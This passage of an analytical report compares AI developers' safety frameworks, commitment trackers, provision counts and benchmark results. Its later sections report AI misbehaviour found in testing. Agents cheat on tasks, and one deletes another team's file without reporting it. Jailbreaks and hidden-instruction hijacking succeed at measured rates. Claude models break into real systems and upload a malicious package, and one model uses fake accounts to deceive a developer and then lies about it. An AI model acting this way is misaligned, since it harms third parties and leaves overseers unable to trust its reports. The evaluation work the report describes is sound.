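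xAI then removed the limit. In its current framework, which took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) promises to release a model only if it determines that the risks are "acceptable". The framework sets no maximum score on MASK or any other test, so no MASK score would by itself be a breach. xAI still runs MASK, and its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) includes a correction to its MASK results made five days after the card's original date.

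### What makes a commitment checkable

Outsiders can check a promise most easily if it has a number, a clear trigger, a deadline and a public result. The commitments in these cases had different combinations of these features.

| Commitment | Number | Trigger | Deadline | Public result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI: update its draft framework | Not needed | Publication of the draft | Three months | The new framework itself |
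| xAI: limit dishonesty | Below 50% on MASK | Deployment of a model | Before deployment | A score in the model card |
| xAI: limit answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions | Below 1 in 20 | Deployment of a model | Before deployment | Partial in November 2025, no figure in April 2026 |
| OpenAI: add misalignment safeguards | None | A High cybersecurity rating, perhaps combined with autonomy | Before large-scale internal use | The rating and a partial description of the safeguards |
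| Google: evaluate an updated model | None | A "material increase in performance" | When such an update occurs | A spokesperson's statement |

A numeric limit is hard to check if the company doesn't define the test. The xAI frameworks that set the limit on dishonesty also set one for biology and chemistry. In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI reported that its filter missed 3 percent of restricted biology requests, which is within the limit. When the requests contained hidden instructions designed to fool the filter, it missed 20 percent of the biology requests and 12 percent of the chemistry requests. xAI never said whether the limit applied to such attacks. The model might also have refused some of the requests that got past the filter, so these figures don't prove a breach.

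In the April 2026 card, xAI wrote only that its filter refuses "almost all direct requests" of this kind. That phrase could describe a filter that stops 96 percent, which would be within the limit, or one that stops 94 percent, which would exceed it unless the model itself refused some of the rest.

Triggers are hard to check when the company decides whether it has reached them. In one case, OpenAI judged both the model's cybersecurity rating and its autonomy, and finding more autonomy would have created more work before release. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" in a passage Gallagher quotes, though he didn't think the pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. A score on a public test leaves less room for this pressure than a judgement about whether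 an ability is "material" or "long-range".

A checkable promise can still be a poor one. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", the danger the limit was supposed to address. The limit was also lenient, since a model could pass while lying on almost half of the questions.

### Why precise promises lead to more recorded breaches

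The number of breaches a tracker records depends on how many promises a company makes, how often it breaks them, and how often outsiders can tell:

recorded breaches = promises × share broken × share of breaches detected

Suppose one company makes twenty precise promises and breaks two, and outsiders can detect both. A competitor makes five vague promises and breaks four, but nobody can prove it. The tracker records two breaches for the first company and none for the second, although the first kept 90 percent of its promises and the second kept 20 percent.

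This problem showed up in an early list of developers' broken promises and other integrity lapses, which AI Lab Watch announced in *New page*. In a discussion of the announcement, its author explained that OpenAI and Anthropic had more incidents partly because they made more commitments. The author knew of no such incidents at xAI but warned that this was not a sign of virtue, since the company never talked about safety. xAI later published a number and broke its promise within about a week.

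Trackers also find more at the companies they follow more closely. The same author, who was based in the San Francisco Bay Area, heard more about Anthropic than about Google DeepMind, and advised readers to keep this in mind when they saw how short DeepMind's section was.

For these reasons, a tally of breaches is a bad way to rank developers on safety. xAI's own results show how much it can miss. Between Grok 4.1 Thinking and Grok 4.20, the dishonesty rate, on which xAI had set a limit, fell from 0.49 to 0.27. But the share of harmful tasks that the model carried out in AgentHarm, a test of AI agents, rose from 14 to 30 percent. In AgentDojo, which tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent, the attackers' success rate rose from 5 to 33 percent. xAI may have changed how it ran these two tests. It had set no limit for either, so a tracker would have recorded only the improvement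 in dishonesty, the one promise it could check.

OpenAI kept its promise to put misuse safeguards in place for GPT-5.3-Codex, and judged that they reduced the risk enough. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute then developed a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around a model's safeguards on many different requests, in only about ten hours. OpenAI disclosed this in the system card, along with its reasons for thinking the remaining risk was small. The jailbreak is better evidence of how strong those safeguards were than the dispute over the framework's wording is, but a count of broken promises would omit it.

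Critics also worry that publishing breaches punishes the companies that promise the most. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thinks the standard is already very low. In the Nolan article, he says SB 53 requires companies to adopt a safety plan of their choice and be honest about it, "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it". On this view, a company that finds a promise too strict can revise it openly before releasing a model, so it has little excuse for breaking it. This is a good answer to a company that complains about getting caught, but it doesn't solve the problem of comparing that company with one that promised nothing.

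Better record-keeping would solve part of this problem. A tracker could list the same practices for every company and mark each one as never promised, promised but not done, or done, so that a company that promised nothing would no longer appear to have a clean record. The Midas Project's Seoul tracker already did something similar by marking companies down for missing and vague commitments. Trackers could also publish the number of promises they checked alongside the number broken. For example, Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded xAI's dishonesty limit, while Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20 stayed within it.

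Gallagher wants to go further and stop companies from writing the rules they are checked against. In financial reporting, companies must follow accounting standards written by an outside board under a government regulator. If every AI developer had to meet the same precise requirements, a company could no longer avoid a breach by keeping its commitments vague. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that SB 53's flexibility may be a strength. Gallagher accepts that legislators probably shouldn't write the technical rules, and favors a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark in which the government sets the outcomes and licensed private bodies work out how developers must achieve them.

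## Do the different counts and scores agree?

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, came last among the twelve developers whose safety frameworks SaferAI rated. But ConductAtlas lists more provisions for Cohere than for Anthropic, which SaferAI rated highest. Both results can be accurate, because SaferAI judged one document while ConductAtlas counted clauses in six documents.

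### Provision counts for seven developers

ConductAtlas listed the following totals in October 2026. The last column divides each company's provisions by its documents.

| Developer | Documents | Provisions | Provisions per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 17 | 570 | 34 |
| Cohere | 6 | 460 | 77 |
| Anthropic | 8 | 398 | 50 |
| Mistral AI | 8 | 379 | 47 |
| xAI | 5 | 333 | 67 |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 39 | 8 |
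| Google DeepMind | 1 | 0 | Monitoring pending |

Across all 59 platforms in the AI section, the average is 53 provisions per document. A company's total is the product of three quantities:

provisions = documents × words per document × provisions per word

The number of documents depends on what a company publishes and on what ConductAtlas has collected. OpenAI has nearly three times as many documents as Cohere but fewer than half as many provisions per document, so its total is only 24 percent higher. ConductAtlas follows OpenAI's safety page and several of its system cards as well as its contracts, which probably explains the low average. A page that mostly links to other articles adds a document to the count but very few provisions.

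ConductAtlas lists Google under four entries: Gemini with 141 provisions, AI Studio with 67, NotebookLM with 9, and Google DeepMind, where monitoring is pending. Together they hold 217 provisions, fewer than the 260 that ConductAtlas found in two documents from Luma AI, which makes a video generator. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have no entry in the AI section, although all three have published safety frameworks. Perplexity, the AI search service, has 399 provisions, one more than Anthropic.

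Document length and splitting are harder to tell apart, because ConductAtlas doesn't list word counts beside its totals. DeepSeek's average of eight provisions per document is about a seventh of the norm. Its documents might be very short, or the software might have missed most of the text. A word count would help to show which, because eight provisions would be far too few if DeepSeek's terms run to several thousand words.

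Splitting the same text into more provisions raises the total without adding any duties, as evidently happened when ConductAtlas reprocessed its archive in July. Cohere's high average could come from long documents, fine splitting or both, and the published figures don't show which.

### Comparing a count with a rating

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings match. It is 1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when a company's place in one doesn't help predict its place in the other. The calculation below is only an illustration, and neither ConductAtlas nor SaferAI made it. It uses the four developers from the table that have both a provision count and a score in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

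| Developer | Provisions | Rank by provisions | SaferAI score | Rank by score | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 570 | 1 | 33% | 2 | 1 |
| Cohere | 460 | 2 | 8% | 4 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 398 | 3 | 34% | 1 | 4 |
| xAI | 333 | 4 | 16% | 3 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 10. With n companies, the formula gives

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 10) / (4 × 15) = 0

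A coefficient of zero from only four companies is weak evidence that the two measures are unrelated. Four companies can be ordered in 24 ways, so even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in 24. If ConductAtlas had found 63 more provisions at Anthropic, Anthropic would have passed Cohere and the coefficient would have been 0.6.

The choice of count matters even more. Ranking the same four companies by number of documents gives a coefficient of 0.6, while ranking them by provisions per document gives −0.8. Someone could therefore use figures from the same page of ConductAtlas to argue that more governance text goes with better frameworks or with worse ones.

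The dates don't match either. The counts are from October 2026, but SaferAI scored 2025 frameworks that Anthropic and xAI have since replaced. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 Index used evidence up to June and covers six of the developers that ConductAtlas lists: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Combining Google's four entries and repeating the calculation with the overall Index scores gives a coefficient of 0.54. Chance alone would produce a coefficient at least that high about 15 percent of the time.

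Much of the change from 0 to 0.54 comes from which companies are in the sample. The Index excludes Cohere, which has many provisions and a very low SaferAI score, but includes DeepSeek, which is near the bottom by both measures. Most of what ConductAtlas counts concerns personal data, payments and account rules, so there is little reason to expect the total to track the quality of a safety framework. A larger sample might still show some real relationship, perhaps because big companies publish more of everything.

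### Why raters disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind

The ratings agree much more closely with each other than with the counts. Five companies have both a SaferAI score and a grade in the summer 2026 Index, and the two rankings are the same except that Meta and Google DeepMind are swapped, which gives a rank correlation of 0.9. The Index's reviewers worked partly from SaferAI's evidence, so this correlation overstates how well independent judges would agree.

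SaferAI gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent. It reports that AI Lab Watch, which rates developers' safety practices more broadly, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent. Google DeepMind's matching scores are a coincidence, because the two groups assessed different things on different scales.

SaferAI attributes the difference in scores to having read only the frameworks, whereas AI Lab Watch and the Index also considered safety research and model cards. It credits Meta's framework with more explicit risk modeling and more detailed commitments to monitor models after release. It marked Google DeepMind down for discretionary wording.

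The comparison between Meta and Google DeepMind is close, and each led on a different part of risk identification. Meta scored 41 percent for risk modeling and Google DeepMind 13. Meta had described specific ways a disaster could happen, such as a model breaking into a fully patched corporate network without human help, and had listed the abilities a model would need to do it. Google DeepMind led by 43 percent to 18 on covering and explaining the known risks. It was the only company to cover all four areas SaferAI suggested: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research.

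These two groups of criteria each count for 40 percent of risk identification, so the companies' opposite strengths nearly cancel out, and Meta scores 23 percent and Google DeepMind 22. If SaferAI had shifted ten percentage points of weight from risk modeling to the known risks, Google DeepMind would have overtaken Meta in the overall ranking too. Neither set of weights is obviously better, because covering every danger briefly and working out one in detail are both useful, and experts could reasonably disagree about which a company should do first.

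The difference in scope doesn't fully explain the disagreement. The Index's domain for safety frameworks uses SaferAI's own four dimensions as indicators, yet Google DeepMind still got a C there and Meta a C-. The experts had newer documents, but Google DeepMind was also ahead in the winter edition, with a C+ to Meta's D+. So the experts and SaferAI ranked the two companies in opposite orders on the same four dimensions. The experts may have given more weight to how many kinds of danger a framework covers, where Google DeepMind was ahead.

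Google DeepMind ranks higher still in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that scores governance documents separately on several kinds of risk. Google DeepMind's framework and Anthropic's policy each got 2.3 for alignment and control and 2.3 for security and conflict, the highest scores in the essay's table. SaferAI had put Anthropic 14 percentage points ahead of Google DeepMind.

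These results are less contradictory than they look. On SaferAI's criterion for how well a framework covers the known risks, Google DeepMind scored 75 percent and Anthropic 50. Anthropic leads SaferAI's table by 14 points, and about nine of those come from governance, where it scored 49 percent and Google DeepMind 12. A scoring system organized by type of risk can easily give little credit for how a company makes and checks its decisions.

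SaferAI says that the different assessments "complement rather than contradict each other". That is a fair answer for readers who have time to learn what each one covers, but it is less helpful to an investor or official who wants to know whether Meta is behind Google DeepMind. The answer depends on whether Meta's research record and model cards should count and on which risks matter most, and raters have already decided both by the time they publish a score.

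### How SaferAI's peer ceiling changed

Scores can also change between versions of a study without any company changing its documents. One version of SaferAI's paper gave its peer ceiling as both 51 and 54 percent. A newer version gives 54 percent throughout the main text but 52 percent in an appendix table.

The three values differ only because the ceiling for risk analysis and evaluation is 28, 39 or 30 percent. The weights in the appendix of *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* show how SaferAI reached 39. Setting a risk tolerance counts for 35 percent of that dimension, and turning the tolerance into working thresholds counts for 65. The best marks from all the companies give ceilings of 23 percent for setting the tolerance and 48 percent for the thresholds:

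0.35 × 23 + 0.65 × 48 ≈ 39

The figures of 28 and 30 percent match the top company's score in the dimension, which was OpenAI's in the main results and Meta's in the appendix. SaferAI evidently used that score for this one dimension instead of combining the best marks, which made the ceiling too low.

The corrected value may still be about a point too high. It relies on a top mark of 75 percent for the commitment to pause development, but SaferAI elsewhere gives 50 percent as the best mark on that criterion. With 50 percent as the top mark, the ceiling would be about 36 percent for the dimension and 53 percent overall.

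The appendix also seems to contain some older scores. In the appendix, Meta ranks first on risk analysis and evaluation with 30 percent, ahead of OpenAI with 25, while in the main results OpenAI ranks first with 28 and Meta second with 27. Anthropic's overall score is 35 percent in the appendix instead of 34, and Meta's is 22 instead of 21. Both tables list the twelve companies in the same overall order. SaferAI published enough detail to trace these differences, but anyone who quotes a single percentage should say which version it came from.

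### How much scorers and software get wrong

A one-point lead in SaferAI's table can depend on a single judgement. Coverage of known risks makes up 5 percent of the total score, so one step on that criterion, from 25 to 50 percent or from 50 to 75, changes the total by 1.25 points. Anthropic got 50 percent for coverage. A scorer who gave it 25 would have put OpenAI level with Anthropic or slightly ahead. SaferAI acknowledges that the boundary between a 25 and a 50 "is not always sharp".

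Most of the 65 criteria have less weight than this, and errors on many criteria tend to cancel out. Suppose each mark is typically off by 12 points, about half a step in the middle of the scale, and that the errors are independent and the criteria equally weighted. A company's total would then typically be off by

12 / √65 ≈ 1.5 points

and the gap between two companies by about 2.1 points. On these assumptions, the order of Meta and Google DeepMind is close to a coin toss, while Anthropic's 26-point lead over Cohere is safe. Real errors may not be independent, though. A scorer who is generous to clearly written documents would be generous to the same company many times, and averaging wouldn't remove that.

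Language models make it practical to classify far more text, but someone has to check the results. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot by the MIT AI Risk Initiative and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which hosts the AGORA archive. The researchers gave six documents to five language models and six human reviewers and compared their classifications. They chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, then used it to label more than 950 AGORA documents by the risks, actors and industries they cover.

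The pilot's design is sound, but CSET's summary omits how often the chosen model matched the reviewers and how often the reviewers matched one another. Judging the model requires both numbers. A model that agrees with people on 80 percent of the labels is about as good as another person if people also agree with each other on 80 percent. If they agree with each other on 95 percent, the model is making many mistakes that a person wouldn't.

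Six documents are also a small sample, even though each one yields many labels. They can include only a few styles of drafting, while the archive ranges from federal legislation to company policies. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* says the collection consists mostly of documents proposed by American government bodies, most of them federal. A model could do well on bills and still misread safety frameworks, which have no standard format and often mix promises with descriptions of research.

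The project has since grown to cover more than 1,000 documents, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (April 2026). The team has evaluated the method for reliability, but a systematic validation study is still under way, according to the page for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*. Until the study is finished, the team is spot-checking for mistakes and correcting them, and it asks readers to treat the patterns as indicative.

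The April update also reduced the coverage scale from five levels to three (none, minimal and good) because the shorter scale was more reliable, according to *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, a summary from the newsletter Learn By Doing With Steven. The researchers also rewrote the model's instructions to make it less overconfident. Both changes are sensible, but differences between the 2025 and 2026 results may reflect them instead of new laws.

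According to the same summary, the model tends to wrongly label a document as covering the risk of "governance failure" when the document uses broad terms such as "risk management". In the 2025 results, governance failure was among the most covered risks, and CSET listed it first. Almost any law or policy about AI uses such terms, so the error may account for part of that result. The risk could still be widely covered, but the error makes its high ranking unreliable.

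Switching to another model would not simply remove such errors. Tech Policy Press' *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* describes a study in which several models did the same structured analysis of 91 policies and differed in how much attention they gave to subjects such as civil rights and economic resilience. The researchers tested the results on 883 more documents. They caution that the differences could come from a model's training, its instructions or ordinary variation from run to run. If a tracker relies on one model, as ConductAtlas does for its severity ratings, a rating could change when the supplier updates the model, even if the clause stays the same.

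A related MIT project has a better baseline for judging models. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently read reports of AI incidents, and the researchers compared eight models with the experts. They can therefore measure how much the experts disagree with each other before counting a model's disagreement as an error. Incident reports are a different kind of text from safety frameworks, so a good result on them wouldn't show that the same model can classify the frameworks.

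Trackers vary widely in what they let outsiders learn about scoring error.

| Tracker | How it produces its judgements | What outsiders can learn about agreement |
|---|---|---|
| White House study by Wang and colleagues | Two people scored all 480 items independently | Published: they agreed on 75.6% |
| SaferAI | One person scored each criterion, two others reviewed the marks, and the team settled disagreements | No figure, but outsiders can rescore the quoted passages |
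| METR's nine elements | Researchers marked each element as present or absent | No figure, but outsiders can check the policies themselves |
| ConductAtlas | Software and language models label each clause | Confidence labels, but no error rate; outsiders can relabel a sample |
| AI Safety Index | Seven experts graded the domains they knew best | Impossible to compute, because individual grades are confidential |

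### What would settle the disagreements

Provision counts can be compared across companies only if they use the same unit. Trackers could define a provision as one duty, right or prohibition that applies to one party. Three duties would then count as three provisions, whether they appear in one sentence or three. Trackers could also use the same types of documents for every company, such as the current safety framework, usage policy, terms of service and privacy policy, and publish word counts alongside the totals. Whenever the counting software changes, they could test it on a small set of documents already divided into provisions by hand to see how much the count changes.

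Ratings need blind double scoring, in which two people score the same passages without seeing each other's marks. Removing company names would help as well, though an expert would recognize some frameworks from the wording alone. SaferAI wouldn't have to repeat all 780 judgements. If a second person scored a random sample of 100 and agreed on 75, the standard error would be

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 100) ≈ 0.043

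or about four percentage points, which is precise enough to tell good agreement from poor. Because SaferAI uses seven marks, it should also report how far apart the scorers were. A disagreement between 75 and 90 percent matters less than one between 10 and 75.

For automated labels, the most useful addition would be two error rates for each category, the share of real cases the software misses and the share of other documents it wrongly flags. False reports distort the count most when a category is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 documents discuss the welfare of AI systems. The software catches 45 of them, or 90 percent, but wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 950, which adds about 47. The tracker would report about 92 documents instead of 50, and more than half of those would be mistakes.

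If the tracker published those error rates, readers could correct the total:

true share = (reported share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In this example, the corrected share is (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 5 percent, which matches the true share. The correction works only if the error rates come from similar documents. Rates measured on federal bills could give a badly wrong answer for company safety frameworks, so a tracker would have to test its software separately on each kind of document it counts.

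## Do stronger documents go with safer practice?

Raters could agree on every document score and still be measuring only how well companies write. Most people who consult the scores want to know about safety practice, such as whether a developer runs its tests properly and holds back a model when a safeguard fails. For that use, the scores are valid only to the degree that they measure practice. Developers with the best frameworks also tend to do well when outsiders test their models, which gives the scores some support. But that pattern rests largely on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it changes with the choice of test.

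### Why a document might matter, and why it might not

A written promise gives people something to enforce. California's attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its framework, and an employee who objects to a rushed release can point to the sentence it would violate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind SaferAI's ratings, adds that once a company has stated the most risk it will accept, outsiders can see whether it later accepts more.

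A good framework also makes particular people responsible. Anthropic names an executive who is responsible for its policy. According to the Future of Life Institute, it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the leadership's agreement. If nobody at a company has the job of stopping a release, the company may break its promise to stop one when a deadline is near.

Breaking a precise promise is embarrassing and sometimes illegal, so a company that doesn't intend to keep one has a reason not to make it. By this argument, a precise promise is evidence that the company intends to keep it, and the evidence is stronger the more the company would be harmed by breaking it. California's penalty is small for companies of this size, so most of the deterrent has to come from customers, staff and bad publicity.

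Skeptics reply that only outside audits and tests of models can show whether a developer is safe. A framework mostly describes what staff should do in situations that may not have arisen yet, and its wording stays the same whether or not they do it. Stelling and colleagues partly support this view, concluding that current frameworks may be more useful to companies improving their own risk management than to outsiders trying to hold them to account.

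### Two errors that look the same on paper

SaferAI concedes that its ratings can be wrong in two directions. It may underrate a company that has good practices but doesn't publish them, and overrate one that publishes good commitments but doesn't follow through. Public text can't separate these cases, as a little arithmetic shows. Suppose a rater simply counts the good practices that a company describes:

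practices described = (practices followed × share published) + practices promised but not followed

Three hypothetical companies each describe 30 practices in their public documents. The first follows 40 practices, publishes 20 of them, and promises another 10 that it doesn't carry out. The second follows 30 and publishes them all. The third follows 15, publishes them all, and promises another 15 that it doesn't carry out. Their documents would get the same score, although the first company follows more than twice as many practices as the third.

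The rater knows only the total on the left of the equation and can't work out the three quantities on the right by reading more carefully. A stricter rubric doesn't help, since it changes which practices count but not what the rater can see. To learn them, someone has to find out independently what at least some of the companies do.

How well documents reflect practice probably depends on the subject. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security, so their documents may understate how well the companies protect model weights. A promise to pause development is good publicity, so companies have less reason to hide it, and outsiders can't test it until a company reaches the point where it would have to pause.

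### The judgement that commitments are an unreliable proxy

In its July 2026 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute concluded that stated commitments were "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". In the summary, the institute bases this on a gap between what leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI say publicly about safety and how their companies behave commercially and lobby on legislation.

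That gap is evidence about sincerity, but it bears only indirectly on safety practice. A company could lobby against a bill it considers badly written and still run every test in its framework, and a chief executive could support regulation while the staff cut corners on safety. The summary's other findings are more relevant. Reviewers gave Meta reasonable marks for its whistleblowing policy, but thought the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. Someone who scored only the policy's text would have overrated Meta.

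The reviewers also found nothing at xAI that linked a breach of its thresholds to a decision about releasing a model, which left the thresholds "effectively non-binding". They urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before a model is used widely within the company, rather than afterwards. These findings support the conclusion that particular companies did little to back particular promises, which is a narrower claim than the headline. To show that commitments are unreliable in general, the institute would have to compare many promises, including those that were kept, with what the companies did.

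Its grades allow a rough comparison between documents and practice. For risk assessment, the panel grades the tests that companies have carried out, not those they have promised. Across the nine companies, the rank correlation between grades for safety frameworks and grades for risk assessment is 0.95, which is close to a perfect match. The correlation between grades for frameworks and grades for current harms, a domain that includes results from outside benchmarks, is 0.74.

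The near-perfect match may partly reflect how much companies publish, because much of the evidence on risk assessment comes from their own publications, such as model cards. A company that publishes little will do badly in both domains however it behaves. The weaker correlation with current harms is more informative, but it depends almost entirely on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and falls to 0.06 among the other six companies. Meta got a C- for its framework and a D- for current harms. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, neither of which has published a framework, got a D- for frameworks and a C- for harms.

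### Comparing documents with model tests

Stanford's HELM project runs many companies' models through the same tests. The Future of Life Institute used its results from late 2025 as evidence, and the figures below come from the institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) and *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025). HELM AIR covers requests that laws or company policies treat as risky, while HELM Safety averages five tests of harmful answers, bias and unnecessary refusals. A score of 1 is the best possible on both.

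| Developer | Framework grade, winter 2025 | HELM AIR | HELM Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Meta | D+ | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| xAI | D+ | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.55 | Not tested |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | 0.79 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The rank correlation between framework grades and HELM AIR scores is 0.53, or 0.80 without Alibaba. Alibaba's model scored higher than Google's and Meta's, even though Alibaba had no published framework. One possible explanation is Chinese regulation, which the Future of Life Institute considers the main reason for Alibaba's rating in the 2026 Index. A rating of voluntary documents doesn't measure the precautions a company takes because its government requires them.

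HELM Safety's averages make the companies look more alike than they are. xAI's average of 0.84 isn't far below OpenAI's 0.98, but on HarmBench, one of the five tests, xAI scored 0.40 and OpenAI 0.98. The other four tests are easy enough that every company scored above 0.9, which narrows the gap between the averages.

### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a newer and more demanding set of tests, appeared on 1 December 2026. It publishes results from 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. Gray Swan is a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, and Zico Kolter, its co-founder and chief scientist, is the person most associated with the tracker. Gray Swan's staff write the benchmarks and keep the questions private so that developers can't train on them.

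One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The benchmark has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times because a model may cheat on one attempt and not on the next.

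OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8 percent and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent. SaferAI ranks the four companies' documents in the same order, except that Anthropic ranks above OpenAI, so the rank correlation is 0.8. With only four companies, a match at least that close would occur by chance one time in six.

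That comparison uses each company's best result, and choosing other models changes the ranking. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent of runs, more than Grok 4.7. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent, more than Gemini 4 Neon. The gap between Google's best and worst models is wider than the gap between the best models from OpenAI and xAI, so a single document score for Google could not have predicted how any one of its models would behave. The results are also imprecise. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, and its upper end is just below Gemini 4 Neon's result.

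The ranking changes again for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon resisted best, with Anthropic's models close behind. Attackers had a 2.3 percent chance of hijacking Argon at least once in 15 different attacks, compared with 94.3 percent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which came last.

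Frameworks deal with severe risks, so the most relevant tests are those on chemical and biological weapons. Gray Swan found that a single attempt to get around the safeguards on chemical weapons succeeded 1.4 percent of the time with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent of the time with Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the figures were 2.9 and 6.2 percent. OpenAI's document also scored higher than Google DeepMind's, so the two companies rank in the same order on their documents and on these tests.

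Low rates for a single attempt can still leave a determined attacker with good odds. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which, for 50 attempts, is about 51 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 95 percent for Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from their failures and companies can suspend accounts that keep trying. But the calculation shows why a developer that promises "adequate" safeguards needs to say how many attempts they should withstand.

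Gray Swan has commercial ties to the industry it rates. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but Faisal notes that it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models lead the benchmark on cheating. This is a good reason for someone else to repeat the tests, though it isn't evidence that the results are wrong.

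### Other tests and what they leave out

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched its own safety index on the same day. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines four public evaluations with a new one that uses common tricks for getting around refusals. A model gains points for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones on the same subject, with more weight on the refusals. If only refusals counted, a model that refused everything would come first.

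The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns, such as weapons of mass destruction and child abuse. It leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgement or context. It also ranks models instead of companies, so any comparison with document scores depends on which model represents each developer.

A model's score also depends on how its developer releases it. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through the developer's own service, including any filters, but runs open-weight models without separate safety filters. This is realistic because anyone who downloads a model can leave the filters off. However, two equally cautious models could get different scores because one company kept its weights private. Nvidia and Microsoft, which both publish safety frameworks that SaferAI has rated, helped develop the list of risks behind the index.

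Government testing produced a different order from Gray Swan's, with Anthropic ahead of OpenAI. The UK AI Security Institute counted how often models broke the rules of its hacking tests to reach their goal. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 percent of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent. These results don't contradict Gray Swan's, because they cover older models and different tasks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, ranked the safeguards on models from Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of those on models from Google and xAI.

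The most consistent result is that Anthropic and OpenAI, which have the highest document scores, usually do better than xAI. The results are much less clear for the companies in between, where a buyer or regulator would most need help. The tests also provide almost no information about many of the practices SaferAI rates. A test of refusals can't show whether a company protects its weights from theft, listens to its internal critics or would stop training a dangerous model.

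### Serious failures at a top-rated developer

Anthropic's safety framework ranks first with both SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In its September account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but that a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

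Anthropic judged this behavior misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case that did involve deception. According to Semafor's *anthropic openai models attempt to fool humans*, a Claude Mythos model wrote malicious code and used fake accounts to urge a human developer to add it to a project. The model then falsely claimed to have made an innocent mistake. The testers had asked it to carry out cyberattacks, but Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, says Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive".

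These incidents show that a top-rated framework does not guarantee safe practice. Neither SaferAI nor the Future of Life Institute claims that it does, but a customer who sees only a ranking might assume so. SaferAI's reviewers could not have discovered a wrongly configured test network by reading Anthropic's policy.

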